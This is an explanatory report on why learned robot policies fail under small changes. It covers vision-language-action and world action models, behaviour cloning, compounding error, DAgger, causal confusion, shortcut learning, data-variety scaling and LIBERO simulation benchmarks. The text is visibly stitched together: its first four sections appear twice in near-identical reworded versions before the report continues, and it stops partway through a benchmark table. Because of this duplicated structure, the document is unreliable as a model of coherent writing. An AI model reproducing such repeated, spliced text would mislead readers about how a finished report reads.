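# Robot Brittleness and General Intelligence: What Learned Manipulation and Navigation Show

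## How robots are trained and what is in dispute

In robot learning, engineers train a program on data to control a robot, instead of using the older method of writing out each movement. The trained program is called a *policy*, and it turns what the robot senses into what the robot does next. Most policies in current research are neural networks, and the better ones can fold laundry or load a dishwasher. But many of them fail when someone moves the camera, swaps the object or rewords the instruction. This is *brittleness*, a large drop in success after a change that a person would barely notice or would easily handle. Brittleness is a practical problem for anyone who wants to put a robot to work, and it also figures in arguments about *general intelligence*, meaning competence across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones.

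### From camera image to motor command

Robots already attempt tasks like putting a cup on a shelf. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that steers a humanoid robot to a table, where it picks up a watering can, takes a few steps and places the can in a bin on the bottom shelf.

The policy takes as input one or more camera images, the instruction as text, and *proprioception*, the robot's reading of its own joint angles and gripper opening. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write the policy as π(A | o). Here o is the observation, meaning all of those inputs at the current moment, and A is an *action chunk*, a sequence of future movements that the network outputs together. The bar means "given", so π(A | o) is the probability of each possible chunk given the current observation.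 Most such policies keep no record of earlier moments. If a cup rolls behind a box, nothing in the next observation shows where it went.

Chunks help because large networks are slow. OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters and publicly downloadable weights, runs about six times a second on a single high-end graphics card. Robots often take commands tens or hundreds of times a second.

*CLIFT* (2026), a study that adapts a DeepMind model to a humanoid, describes how one robot turns camera images into movement. The policy receives a regular and a wide-angle image from the robot's head, plus the state of its body. It outputs a 1.6-second chunk of targets: joint angles for the arms and hands, and a walking speed and heading for the legs. A separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error, scored by a reward), converts those targets into commands for every joint and keeps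 the robot upright. When the chunk ends, the policy takes new images and computes the next one. Moving a cup for twenty seconds therefore takes about a dozen chunks. If the cup slips just after a chunk begins, more than a second passes before the policy receives an image of the slip.

### Training by copying

The robot's movements come from human demonstrations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the test's designer says that someone drives the robot remotely through the task hundreds of times, and engineers then train a model on the recordings. The remote driving is called *teleoperation*, and training a policy to copy the recordings is called *behaviour cloning*. Each recording pairs what the cameras showed with what the person made the robot do at that moment. Training adjusts the network until the same images produce much the same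 movements. In its plain form, the method scores the network only on how closely it matches the demonstrator, not on whether it completes a task such as putting a cup on a shelf.

Collecting hundreds of demonstrations for every task takes a lot of labour, so developers look for knowledge they can reuse. They first train a network on a large and varied body of data (*pretraining*), then train it more briefly on data from the robot and task at hand (*fine-tuning*). To build a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, developers start with a network pretrained on images and text from the web, which can already answer questions about pictures, and train it on robot data to output movements. RT-2 introduced the term in 2023. It represents each robot action as text tokens, the units a language model works in, so the network can output a movement the same way it outputs a word.

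Web data are attractive because they contain cups of many shapes, while a set of robot recordings may contain only one cup. Robot datasets have also grown, and the company Physical Intelligence trained its π0 model on about 10,000 hours of such data. Fine-tuning can require far less data, and Kadam and Parsa list several systems that learned a new task after about 50 demonstrations.

A *world action model* usually starts from a network that generates video, and predicts both what the robot's cameras will see next and the movements to make. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) write the probability of a video together with its actions as the probability of the video, given the instruction and what has happened so far, times the probability of the actions, given that video. For the cup, the video would show a hand closing on it and lifting, and the actions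 would be the joint movements that produce that motion. Ye and colleagues train one network to predict both at once. In *From World Models to World Action Models*, Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) distinguish world action models from plain *world models*, which predict how a scene will change under a given action but do not choose the action. Under their definition, a world action model may also keep its prediction as numbers inside the network, without turning them into a picture.

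Ye and colleagues build world action models at NVIDIA, so they have an interest in the comparison, but their example of what a VLA lacks is useful. A VLA can move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift because it learned to recognize her face from web data and to move objects from robot data. They write that it fails when told to untie a shoelace unless its robot data included untying. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* that both kinds of model still depend on their robot data. Their study replaced the trained robot policy with a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, which chose each movement.

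### A ladder of novelty

A policy's *training distribution* is the range of situations that its training data cover. If the demonstrators always placed one blue cup on the left half of one counter, in daylight, that is the training distribution for the task. Any difference between it and the situations in testing or use is a *distribution shift*. Roboticists usually take generalisation to mean performance on tasks outside the training distribution. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) make this more exact in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*. They classify changes to a base task by whether they affect the camera image, the wording of the instruction, the movement an expert would make, or some combination of these. They identify 22 kinds of change and illustrate them with the task of putting a carrot on a plate. For the cup task, six broader levels are enough.

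| What is new | Example | What changes for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The cup stands 20 cm further left | Image and movement |
| Lighting or camera | Someone switches on a lamp or tilts the camera | Image only |
| Object | A wine glass replaces the cup | Image, wording and movement |
| Room | Another kitchen, with another shelf | Image, and usually movement |
| Task | "Turn the cup upside down" | Wording and movement |
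| Robot body | A different arm or gripper | Image and movement |

The order runs roughly from small departures to large ones, as a person would judge them, but failure rates do not always follow it. In Gao and colleagues' trials on a physical arm, the policies generally performed better under purely visual changes than under changes that required new movements. Camera angle was the exception. Tilting the camera does not change the correct movement, but the policies handled it poorly, and simulation tests have found the same weakness.

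A new room can differ in light, clutter and shelf height all at once, yet leave out changes that matter more. Rivière and Denain (2026) suggest in *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, that a robot may cope more easily with an unfamiliar kitchen than with objects in an unfamiliar state, such as a plate with more food stuck to it or a nearly full dishwasher.

The claim that a policy generalises means very little unless it specifies what kind of change the policy was tested on. By Gao and colleagues' tally, the paper that introduced OpenVLA tested reworded instructions, the paper that introduced π0 did not, and neither tested a change in camera position. The two papers' results are therefore not directly comparable, because they cover different kinds of change.

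A model's success with one kind of change may not predict its success with another. Gao and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.84 between models' results on different purely visual changes, so a model that handled one well tended to handle the others well. Between changes of different categories, the average correlation was 0.02, which is almost no relationship. Their main comparison covered only three models, with five trials per condition, so I would not rely on the exact figures.

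## How robots are trained and what is in dispute

In robot learning, engineers train a program on data to control a robot, instead of writing out each movement as in older methods. The trained program, called a *policy*, takes in what the robot senses and outputs what it does next. Most policies in current research are neural networks, and the better ones can fold laundry or load a dishwasher. Many of them also fail when somebody moves the camera, swaps the object or rewords the instruction. This is *brittleness*, a large loss of success under a change that a person would barely notice or would easily handle. Brittleness is a practical problem for deploying robots, and it also comes up in arguments about *general intelligence*, meaning competence across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones.

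### From camera image to motor command

Robots already attempt tasks such as putting a cup on a shelf. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that steers a humanoid to a table, where the robot picks up a watering can, takes a few steps and places the can in a bin on the bottom shelf.

The policy takes as input one or more camera images, the instruction as text, and *proprioception*, the robot's reading of its own joint angles and gripper opening. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write the policy as π(A | o), the probability of each possible A given o. Here o is the observation, which combines all of those inputs at the current moment, and A is an *action chunk*, a sequence of future movements that the network outputs at once. Most such policies keep no record of earlier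 moments, so if the cup rolls behind a box, the policy has no information about where it went.

Predicting actions in chunks helps because large networks are slow. OpenVLA, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, runs about six times a second on a single high-end graphics card, but robots often take commands tens or hundreds of times a second.

*CLIFT* (2026), a study that adapts a DeepMind model to a humanoid, describes how one robot turns camera images into movement. The policy receives a regular and a wide-angle image from the robot's head, plus the state of its body. It then outputs a 1.6-second chunk of targets: joint angles for the arms and hands, and a walking speed and heading for the legs. A separate controller, which its developers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error, scored by a reward), converts those targets into commands for every joint and keeps the robot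 upright. After each chunk, the policy takes new images and computes the next one. Moving a cup for twenty seconds takes about a dozen chunks, and if the cup slips just after a chunk begins, more than a second passes before the policy receives an image of the slip.

### Training by copying

The movements come from people. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the test's designer says that somebody drives the robot remotely through the task hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings. Driving the robot this way is called *teleoperation*, and training a model to copy the recordings is called *behaviour cloning*. Each recording pairs what the cameras showed at each moment with what the person made the robot do. Training adjusts the model until the same images produce much the same movements. In its plain form, the method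 scores the model only on how closely it matches the demonstrator, not on whether the robot completes the task.

Collecting hundreds of demonstrations for every task takes a lot of labour, so developers look for knowledge they can reuse. *Pretraining* is a first round of training on large and varied data, and *fine-tuning* is a shorter, later round on data from the robot and task at hand. Developers build a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, by taking a network pretrained on images and text from the web, which can already answer questions about pictures, and training it on robot data to output movements. RT-2 introduced the term in 2023. Its developers wrote each robot action as text tokens, the units a language model works in, so that the network could output movements the same way it outputs words.

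Web data are useful for training robots because they include cups of many shapes, while a set of robot recordings may include only one. Robot datasets have also grown, and the company Physical Intelligence trained its π0 model on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Fine-tuning can require far less data. Kadam and Parsa list several systems that learned a new task after about 50 demonstrations.

A *world action model* usually starts from a network that generates video. It predicts both what the robot's cameras will see next and the movements to make. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) write the probability of a video together with its actions as the probability of the video, given the instruction and what has happened so far, times the probability of the actions, given that video. For the cup, the video would show a hand closing on it and lifting, and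 the actions would be the joint movements that produce that motion. Ye and colleagues train one network to predict both at once. In *From World Models to World Action Models*, Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) distinguish this from a plain *world model*, which predicts how a scene will change under a given action but does not choose the action. Their definition also allows the prediction to stay inside the network as numbers, without being turned into a picture.

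Ye and colleagues build world action models at NVIDIA, so they have an interest in the comparison, but they give a useful example of what a VLA lacks. A VLA can move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift because it learned to recognize her from web data and to move objects from robot data. But they write that if told to untie a shoelace, it fails unless its robot data included untying. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* that both kinds of model still depend on their robot data. In their own study, they replaced the trained robot policy with a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, which chose each movement.

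### A ladder of novelty

A policy's *training distribution* is the range of situations that its training data cover. For example, if demonstrators always placed one blue cup on the left half of one counter in daylight, the training distribution covers only those situations. Any difference between it and the situations in testing or use is a *distribution shift*. Roboticists usually take generalisation to mean performance on tasks outside the training distribution. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) makes this more precise by classifying changes to a base task according to whether they affect the camera image, the wording of the instruction, the movement an expert would make, or some combination of these. It identifies 22 kinds of change and illustrates them with the task of putting a carrot on a plate. This report uses six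 broader levels of change for the cup example.

| What is new | Example | What changes for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The cup stands 20 cm further left | Image and movement |
| Lighting or camera | Someone switches on a lamp or tilts the camera | Image only |
| Object | A wine glass replaces the cup | Image, wording and movement |
| Room | Another kitchen, with another shelf | Image, and usually movement |
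| Task | "Turn the cup upside down" | Wording and movement |
| Robot body | A different arm or gripper | Image and movement |

The order runs roughly from what a person would judge to be small departures to large ones, but failure rates do not always follow it. In Gao and colleagues' trials on a physical arm, the policies generally coped better with purely visual changes than with changes that required new movements. The exception was camera angle, where the policies struggled even though the correct movement stayed the same. Simulation tests have found the same weakness.

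Moving a robot to a new room changes the light, the clutter and the shelf height all at once, but it can leave out changes that matter more. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) suggest that a robot may cope with an unfamiliar kitchen more easily than with familiar things in an unfamiliar state, such as a plate with more food stuck to it or a nearly full dishwasher.

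The claim that a policy generalises means very little unless the level of generalisation is specified. By Gao and colleagues' tally, the paper that introduced OpenVLA tested reworded instructions, the paper that introduced π0 did not, and neither tested changes in camera position. The two papers' results are therefore not directly comparable, because they answer different questions about generalisation.

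Success with one kind of change may not predict success with another. Gao and colleagues measured how well models' results on one kind of change correlated with their results on another. The average correlation between purely visual changes was 0.84, so a model that handled one well tended to handle the others well. Between changes of different categories it was 0.02, which is almost no relationship. Their main comparison covered only three models, with five trials per condition, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, they don't support the idea that generalisation is a single quantity that a policy has more or less of.

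*Zero-shot* means that a robot was tested in a new setting without further training for it, but the term doesn't specify what was new about the setting. Parada reports that one DeepMind model adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with typically fewer than 200 examples. This is not zero-shot, because the model needs those examples to adapt. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* notes that DeepMind had trained the model on every task in the video that accompanied the same release, so the video shows less novelty than a viewer might suppose.

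Studies also score robots differently. A *success rate* is the share of trials in which the robot completes the whole task. Average task progress gives partial credit, so a robot that lifts a cup but drops it short of the shelf still gets some credit. Ye and colleagues use average task progress for their headline result, that their model does more than twice as well as leading VLAs on new tasks and in new environments.

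### Handling things and moving about

*Manipulation* means changing the position or state of objects, usually with a hand or gripper. *Navigation* means getting from one place to another. The cup task involves both if the shelf is across the room. Navigation tolerates much larger errors than manipulation. Rivière and Denain note that a robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room, but not when it tries to grasp a glass.

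If a gripper opens to 10 cm and the cup is 8 cm wide, the hand can be only 1 cm off centre before a finger hits the cup. If the cup falls over, the robot has to deal with a fallen cup, which the demonstrations may never have included. By contrast, a wheeled robot that drifts 10 cm off course can usually take another image and steer back.

Manipulation also involves contact forces. A robot hand has to grip a cup firmly enough to keep it from slipping, but too much pressure may crack it. The right pressure depends on weight, friction and fragility, none of which a camera measures directly. Navigation mostly avoids this problem, and Rivière and Denain add that it has better *sim-to-real transfer*, meaning that what a policy learns in a simulator carries over more reliably to a physical robot.

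Robots can do more without a sense of touch than some specialists expected. The test designer who spoke to Scientific American had assumed that inserting a key would require force sensing, then learned that Physical Intelligence's robots did it using only camera images, after training on enough demonstrations. Rivière and Denain put the company's average reliability at around 52 per cent across the set of challenges that included the key task, and they found no demonstration of the robots using keys on other locks or doors.

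Manipulation policies mostly output chunks of gripper positions or joint angles, while navigation policies output speeds or points to drive to, often one step at a time. Navigation also depends on where the robot has already been, so five of the seven navigation models that Kadam and Parsa tabulate add past images or extra camera views. The contrast has limits, since a car at speed has little room for error and a humanoid has to manage the forces under its feet at every step. Still, a robot's success at crossing rooms is weak evidence that it can pick up the objects in them.

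### Two inferences about general intelligence

The inference from success is that robots now do such varied physical work that general machine intelligence must be close. Parada makes a similar but milder claim in announcing DeepMind's model, calling it a milestone on the way to "solving AGI in the physical world", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. A milestone can still be far from the goal. That goal is ambitious, since DeepMind, in a statement quoted by Engadget, describes "physical AGI" as getting a robot "to do anything that a human can".

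The inference from failure is that if a robot can no longer place a cup after someone tilts the camera, it lacks whatever makes intelligence general, and so general machine intelligence is not close.

Someone who rejects one inference need not accept the other. Some people reject both because they think a robot's performance depends too heavily on its hands, its sensors and the supply of demonstrations to be much evidence for or against general intelligence. Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy can be hard for machines and the reverse, lends support to that view.

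## Why learned controllers fail outside their training data

Behaviour cloning trains a policy only on situations its demonstrators encountered. Skilled demonstrators make few mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of recovery. A policy can also match its demonstrators by relying on a cue that merely correlates with the task, such as the background, and then fail when that cue changes.

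### How a small mistake grows

If the policy moves the gripper a centimetre too far left, a finger may nudge the cup and tilt it. The next camera image then shows a tilted cup, which no demonstration contains. The network still outputs a movement, but this one is more likely to be wrong than the last, and a second error takes the robot even further from the recordings. Roboticists call this *compounding error*. In one example from *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a study of failures in simulation, a robot failed to grasp a bowl, then carried its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate.

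Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bound how much worse a learned policy can do than the demonstrator it imitates. Suppose a task takes T steps and each step has a loss between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the average probability, over the situations the demonstrator encountered, that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator. The policy's expected total loss then exceeds the demonstrator's by at most εT².

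The limit on the damage grows with the square of the task's length because it assumes that one mistake ruins the rest of the run. If a policy has a chance ε of leaving the demonstrator's path at each step, its chance of leaving at some point in T steps is at most εT. Leaving can ruin at most T steps, so the expected number of ruined steps is at most εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 200, the chance of leaving is at most 0.2, and the expected number of ruined steps is at most 40 of the 200. So a policy that agrees with its demonstrator 99.9 per cent of the time could still do very badly. If the task takes 400 steps, the limit rises to 160.

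Some tasks reach the limit, but only if all the mistakes fall on the first step and the robot can never recover. If the mistakes are spread evenly along the run, the same reasoning gives about 20 instead of 40.

### Collecting corrections

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Engineers train a policy on demonstrations, then run it and let it make mistakes. An expert labels each situation the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken. The engineers add these labeled situations to the data, retrain on all of it, and repeat. For the cup task, the later rounds would include tilted cups, each labeled with the right response.

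DAgger's bound on the extra cost is uTε, plus a small term that does not grow with T. Here ε is the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert in situations the policy itself reaches. The recovery constant, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, the main term is 0.2, compared with 40 for plain copying.

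That comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage. It uses ε = 0.001 in both cases, but a policy's own situations are messier than a demonstrator's, so 0.001 is harder to reach on them. Setting u = 1 also assumes that an expert could correct any mistake while losing only about one step, but no expert can recover from a smashed cup. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the limit is 40 again.

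Besides a forgiving task, the proof requires an expert who can label any situation, unlimited sample runs in every round, and a number of rounds that grows roughly in line with T. It also assumes a bowl-shaped training error with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally lack. Engineers use the method anyway. *χ₀* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, found DAgger-style corrections particularly effective in a flattening stage that caused most of the robot's failures, because the corrections were concentrated there.

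### When actions are continuous

The 2010 bound counts any action that differs from the expert's as a mistake. This suits a video game with a few buttons, but a robot's joint can turn to any angle. If the expert turns it by 30 degrees and the policy by 30.01, that counts as a mistake. By this standard the policy errs at practically every step, so ε is close to 1 and the bound is too loose to be useful.

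*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that measuring the distance between the policy's action and the expert's does not restore the old guarantee. The paper constructs control problems in which a policy can come very close to the expert on the demonstrations, yet its error when it acts is larger than its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows at least as fast as 1.05^H, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. For 200 steps, 1.05^H is about 17,000. This happens even in stable systems, where a disturbance dies away if the controller does nothing. In unstable systems the factor can grow as 2^H, again up to a ceiling.

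A one-dimensional example shows why errors grow. Suppose that at each step the system multiplies any error x by either 1.1 or −1.1. The policy's designers do not know which, because the demonstrations contain no errors to correct. A policy that subtracts 1.1x cancels the error in the first case. In the second, it turns x into −2.2x, so the error more than doubles in size at every step. Subtracting a fixed multiple of x cannot work in both cases. The full proof builds a similar ambiguity into a stable system.

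The result for stable systems covers only policies that are smooth, have no memory, and add the same kind of randomness in every situation. Many current policies break one of these conditions, including those that use action chunking, where the robot carries out several movements before it reacts again, and diffusion policies, which generate a movement by gradually refining random noise. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated their hard case and found that both techniques reduced the error, while plain cloning got worse at acting even as its error on recorded data fell.

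Plain behavior cloning also avoids exponential growth in errors if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues get this spread by adding noise to some of the expert's movements, so that the recordings show how to recover. They also prove that action chunking keeps a policy stable, as long as the system is stable when left alone.

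These theorems give us reason to expect copying to fail, but they describe worst cases. They don't establish that putting a cup on a shelf is one of those cases, and nobody can calculate a robot's failure rate from them. They are also poor evidence about intelligence, because the result for unstable systems applies to every method that learns from expert demonstrations alone. The recordings lack the necessary information, so even a brilliant learner would fail if it had nothing else to learn from.

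### How much compounding error explains

Plain behavioural cloning can fail about as badly in practice as the theory allows. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), cloned policies that predicted one movement at a time succeeded in an average of 0.5 per cent of trials across 51 manipulation tasks. Five other single-step methods, all more elaborate, succeeded in between 0.8 and 9.8 per cent. Recent experiments point to a cause that may matter more than compounding error, the usual explanation.

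Human demonstrators remember what they have just done. They line up a table leg, pause, line it up again and then commit. A policy that receives only the last two camera frames cannot tell whether a pause has just begun or should have ended. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that such policies often hovered over the leg in a simulated furniture task, repeating the approach without ever grasping it. Executing long chunks of actions without replanning helps because it carries the robot through the pause. With scripted demonstrators that kept no memory of earlier steps, long chunks lost their advantage, and policies did best when they replanned at every step or almost every step.

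Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce compounding error directly on the furniture task. Adding data clearly changed the best chunk length at 100 demonstrations, but changed it only modestly between 200 and 1,000. Three rounds of DAgger-style corrections fixed missed insertions but not the hovering, because the demonstrator who provided the corrections had the same habits.

Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, removed the shortage of data by writing a simulated demonstrator with human-like habits that generated unlimited fresh demonstrations. Policies that chose one movement at a time still failed almost completely on two tasks, while policies that committed to 25 movements at a time, a technique called action chunking, did far better. On one of those tasks, a policy that acted on slightly out-of-date observations also did well, even though it chose a new movement at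 every step and compounding error should have hurt it as much as the other single-movement policies. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) also reports matching the performance of action chunking without using chunks, both in simulation and on physical robots.

Park and Levine used scripts instead of people to generate demonstrations, so their results may not carry over fully to human data. Still, their experiments suggest that compounding error does not explain all the failures, and that more demonstrations of the same kind may not fix them.

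In another test, they gave several policies the same information about the robot and the objects but changed the numerical scale of some inputs. The policies had almost identical errors on recorded data but very different success rates. A low error on recorded data is therefore weak evidence, before engineers run a policy, that the robot will work.

### Copying the wrong cue

*Causal confusion* means mistaking something that merely accompanies an expert's action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network trained to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the human driver brakes. The network can fit the recordings very well by braking when the light is on and ignoring the pedestrian in the road. But once the network is in control, the light comes on only if the network brakes,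 so a network that waits for the light never starts braking.

Extra information can make a policy worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment in a video game that compared two networks, only one of which received the car's recent path. That network predicted the human driver's actions better on recorded data, but when driving, it covered about half the distance the other did and had nearly twice as many collisions.

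More recordings of the same kind would not help the network with the dashboard light, because the light comes on with the brake in every one of them. De Haan and colleagues addressed this by training one network to work with many different subsets of its inputs, then finding out which inputs mattered, either by running the policies or by asking an expert about selected situations.

Most manipulation policies keep little or no record of earlier moments, partly because of causal confusion, even though memory would help with the pauses that Zeng and colleagues studied. Evidence on the trade-off is mixed. When Park and Levine gave policies a history of recent observations, the policies fitted the demonstrations better but performed worse, even with unlimited data. Zeng and colleagues got better results with a network that processes older images separately. With 1,000 demonstrations, it succeeded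 on the furniture task 93.2 per cent of the time, compared with 90.6 per cent for the best policy with a short memory.

No general fix has appeared since 2019. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and lists cases from driving and manipulation, including policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint. It notes that each case has so far needed its own fix or costly help from an expert.

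### Guessing the task from the background

A related mistake is *shortcut learning*, in which a network relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in training but has nothing to do with the task. Large robot datasets make this mistake easy. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million recorded episodes, combines datasets that different laboratories gathered separately. Each laboratory tends to have its own table, camera position and short list of tasks, so a network trained on the whole collection can often identify the task from the table without using the instruction.

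In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three simulated policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead. Both tasks were in the training data, but in different datasets.

Xing and colleagues also calculated how strongly backgrounds are linked to tasks across two datasets of equal size. They assumed that the datasets share no tasks or backgrounds, and that tasks and backgrounds vary independently within each. On a scale from 0 (the background reveals nothing about the task) to 1 (it reveals everything), the link is 4/(C + 4), where C is the total variety of tasks and backgrounds within the two datasets, measured in bits. With one task and one background in each dataset, C is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common backgrounds in each,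 C is 8 and the link drops to a third. Sharing tasks or backgrounds between the datasets weakens it further.

They then tested the idea on a physical arm with π0, the Physical Intelligence model. They trained it further on one object filmed from camera A and another filmed from camera B, then swapped the cameras. The model succeeded in 20 per cent of trials and often reached for the object it had learned to associate with the camera. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, raised success on the swapped pairs to 75 per cent. The shortcut disappeared, although none of the new recordings showed the swapped pairs. Adding artificial images of the original scenes from the other camera's position raised success from 20 to 55 per cent.

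This small experiment was designed to produce a shortcut. Xing and colleagues do not identify which shortcuts policies learn from the full collection, so they can't say how much everyday brittleness comes from them. But shortcut learning would help explain why the policies in Gao and colleagues' trials struggled with a tilted camera.

When one camera always goes with one instruction, a policy can fit the recordings equally well by following the camera or the words. The Coke can example therefore doesn't prove that a policy cannot understand instructions. A person would know that the words matter from a lifetime of being asked to do things, not from the recordings. π0 still took the shortcut of following the camera after extensive pretraining, but a few well-chosen demonstrations corrected this.

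### Does more varied data fix it?

If narrow training data cause these failures, the natural remedy is to record demonstrations in more places with more objects. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) tests this on physical robots more thoroughly than any other study discussed here. The researchers used hand-held grippers to collect more than 40,000 demonstrations in many real locations, and ran more than 15,000 robot trials. They trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 environments, each with a different object, and tested them in eight new environments with new objects of the same type.

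With 32 environments and about 50 demonstrations in each, success rates ranged from 85 to 92.5 per cent on four tasks: pouring water, placing a computer mouse, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected all the data for the last two tasks in one afternoon. Variety mattered much more than the number of demonstrations. In one comparison, performance levelled off at 800 demonstrations out of about 6,400 available.

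The gains roughly followed a *power law*, Y = βX^α, where Y is the shortfall from a perfect score, X is the number of training environments or objects, β is a constant, and α is a negative number that sets how fast the shortfall shrinks. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) varied the number of training objects in two other tasks and estimated α at −0.76 and −0.72, which means that each doubling of the number of objects removes about 40 per cent of the remaining shortfall. The margins of error are wide, and for the first task the true figure could be from about 31 to 50 per cent.

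A steady law like this is encouraging because it suggests that engineers can improve reliability by collecting data in more places. But high reliability may require much more data. The 2024 study predicted that a score of 0.99 for placing the mouse would take 1,191 pairs of environments and objects, about 37 times the number collected.

I would not put much weight on that prediction. The fitted line rests on six data points and sets no lower limit on error, which implies that enough variety would eventually remove every failure. If a slippery gripper lowers the score by 3 per cent wherever the robot is, training in more rooms will not raise the score to 0.99. The researchers recognised that some error would remain, but had too few points to estimate it. In *Choose What to Manipulate*, the points curved away from a simple power law, with the gains shrinking as scores neared the maximum.

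Simulation makes it easier to isolate the effect of variety. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) held the number of demonstrations of a cup-stacking task at 1,000 while varying the number of simulated worlds from 10 to 1,000. Performance in 100 unseen scenes kept improving as the number of worlds rose. When the researchers instead added demonstrations within a fixed set of worlds, the gains diminished.

But some kinds of variety in the training data can make a policy worse. Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera viewpoints in a simulated dataset from 2 to 10 and gave each task its own viewpoints. Success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero, because the policy could now identify the task even more precisely from the viewpoint. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that differences in speed among demonstrators can also hurt a policy's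 performance, though a wider range of tasks helped more than extra demonstrations of each task.

Training on one kind of variety does not always help with another. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) describes improving a trained policy further by trial and error. Practising with more objects raised the policy's success on both new objects and new scenes, but practising in more scenes, even 16, hardly helped with new objects.

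The 2024 study trained a separate policy for each task, so its 90 per cent success rate in new rooms is not evidence that a robot could do a new task there. The researchers left new tasks out of the study because they expected to need data from thousands of tasks. Precision may also need its own data. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that handling more settings and moving more precisely are largely separate problems, so a robot could recognise cups in every kitchen and still not be accurate enough to hang one on a hook.

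## Simulation tests that change one condition at a time

Compounding errors and shortcuts explain how a policy can fail. To measure how often policies fail and which changes hurt performance most, testers need thousands of trials that differ in only one respect. This is hard to arrange with a physical robot because daylight shifts, grippers wear and a cup is hard to put back in exactly the same place. In a simulator, a tester can restore a scene exactly, tilt the camera by six degrees and run the same policy again.

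### A test that a memorised movement could pass

The most widely used simulation test for VLAs is LIBERO, a collection of tabletop tasks for a single robot arm. Its designers wanted to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns one task after another, but most developers now use it as a general test. They train on 50 demonstrations of each of 40 tasks and usually run 50 trials per task. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) describes the four groups of ten tasks. The Spatial group varies the objects' positions, and the Object group varies the objects themselves. The Goal group keeps the scene fixed and varies what the robot should do. The Long group combines these variations in tasks with several stages.

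LIBERO's tasks differ from one another, but each is tested under almost the same conditions as in training. *APT* (2026), a study of how policies follow instructions, notes that training and testing use the same tasks, objects and instruction template. Only the objects' starting positions change, and *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes those changes as too small to see. One task is to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and place it in a basket. If the bottle always stands in almost the same spot, a policy can succeed by repeating the movement it learned, even if it hasn't located the bottle.

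Scores on LIBERO are now so high that there is little left to measure. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MVG-WAM*, report 99.1 per cent for a world action model. *Flex-π* (2026), which introduces another, treats its LIBERO results as a measure of how well a model can fit its training actions. A score above 95 per cent shows that a policy can produce the right movement in a familiar scene. To find out whether the policy is tracking an object such as a bottle, researchers have to move the object.

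### Seven kinds of change

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated 14,000 variants of the 40 tasks, each with one kind of change, and tested ten policies that had not been trained on them. They then dropped the variants that all or most of the policies solved, which left 10,030 and made the final test a little harder than a random sample would be. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, succeeded on 59.7 per cent of the camera variants before the cut and 56.4 per cent after it.

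| Change | What the testers altered | Average loss, ten policies (points) | π0 success (%) | π0.5 success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Distance, position and angle of the outside camera | 62 | 14 | 75 |
| Robot's starting pose | Initial joint angles of the arm | 60 | 6 | 78 |
| Image noise | Blur, fog, distortion | 40 | 79 | 90 |
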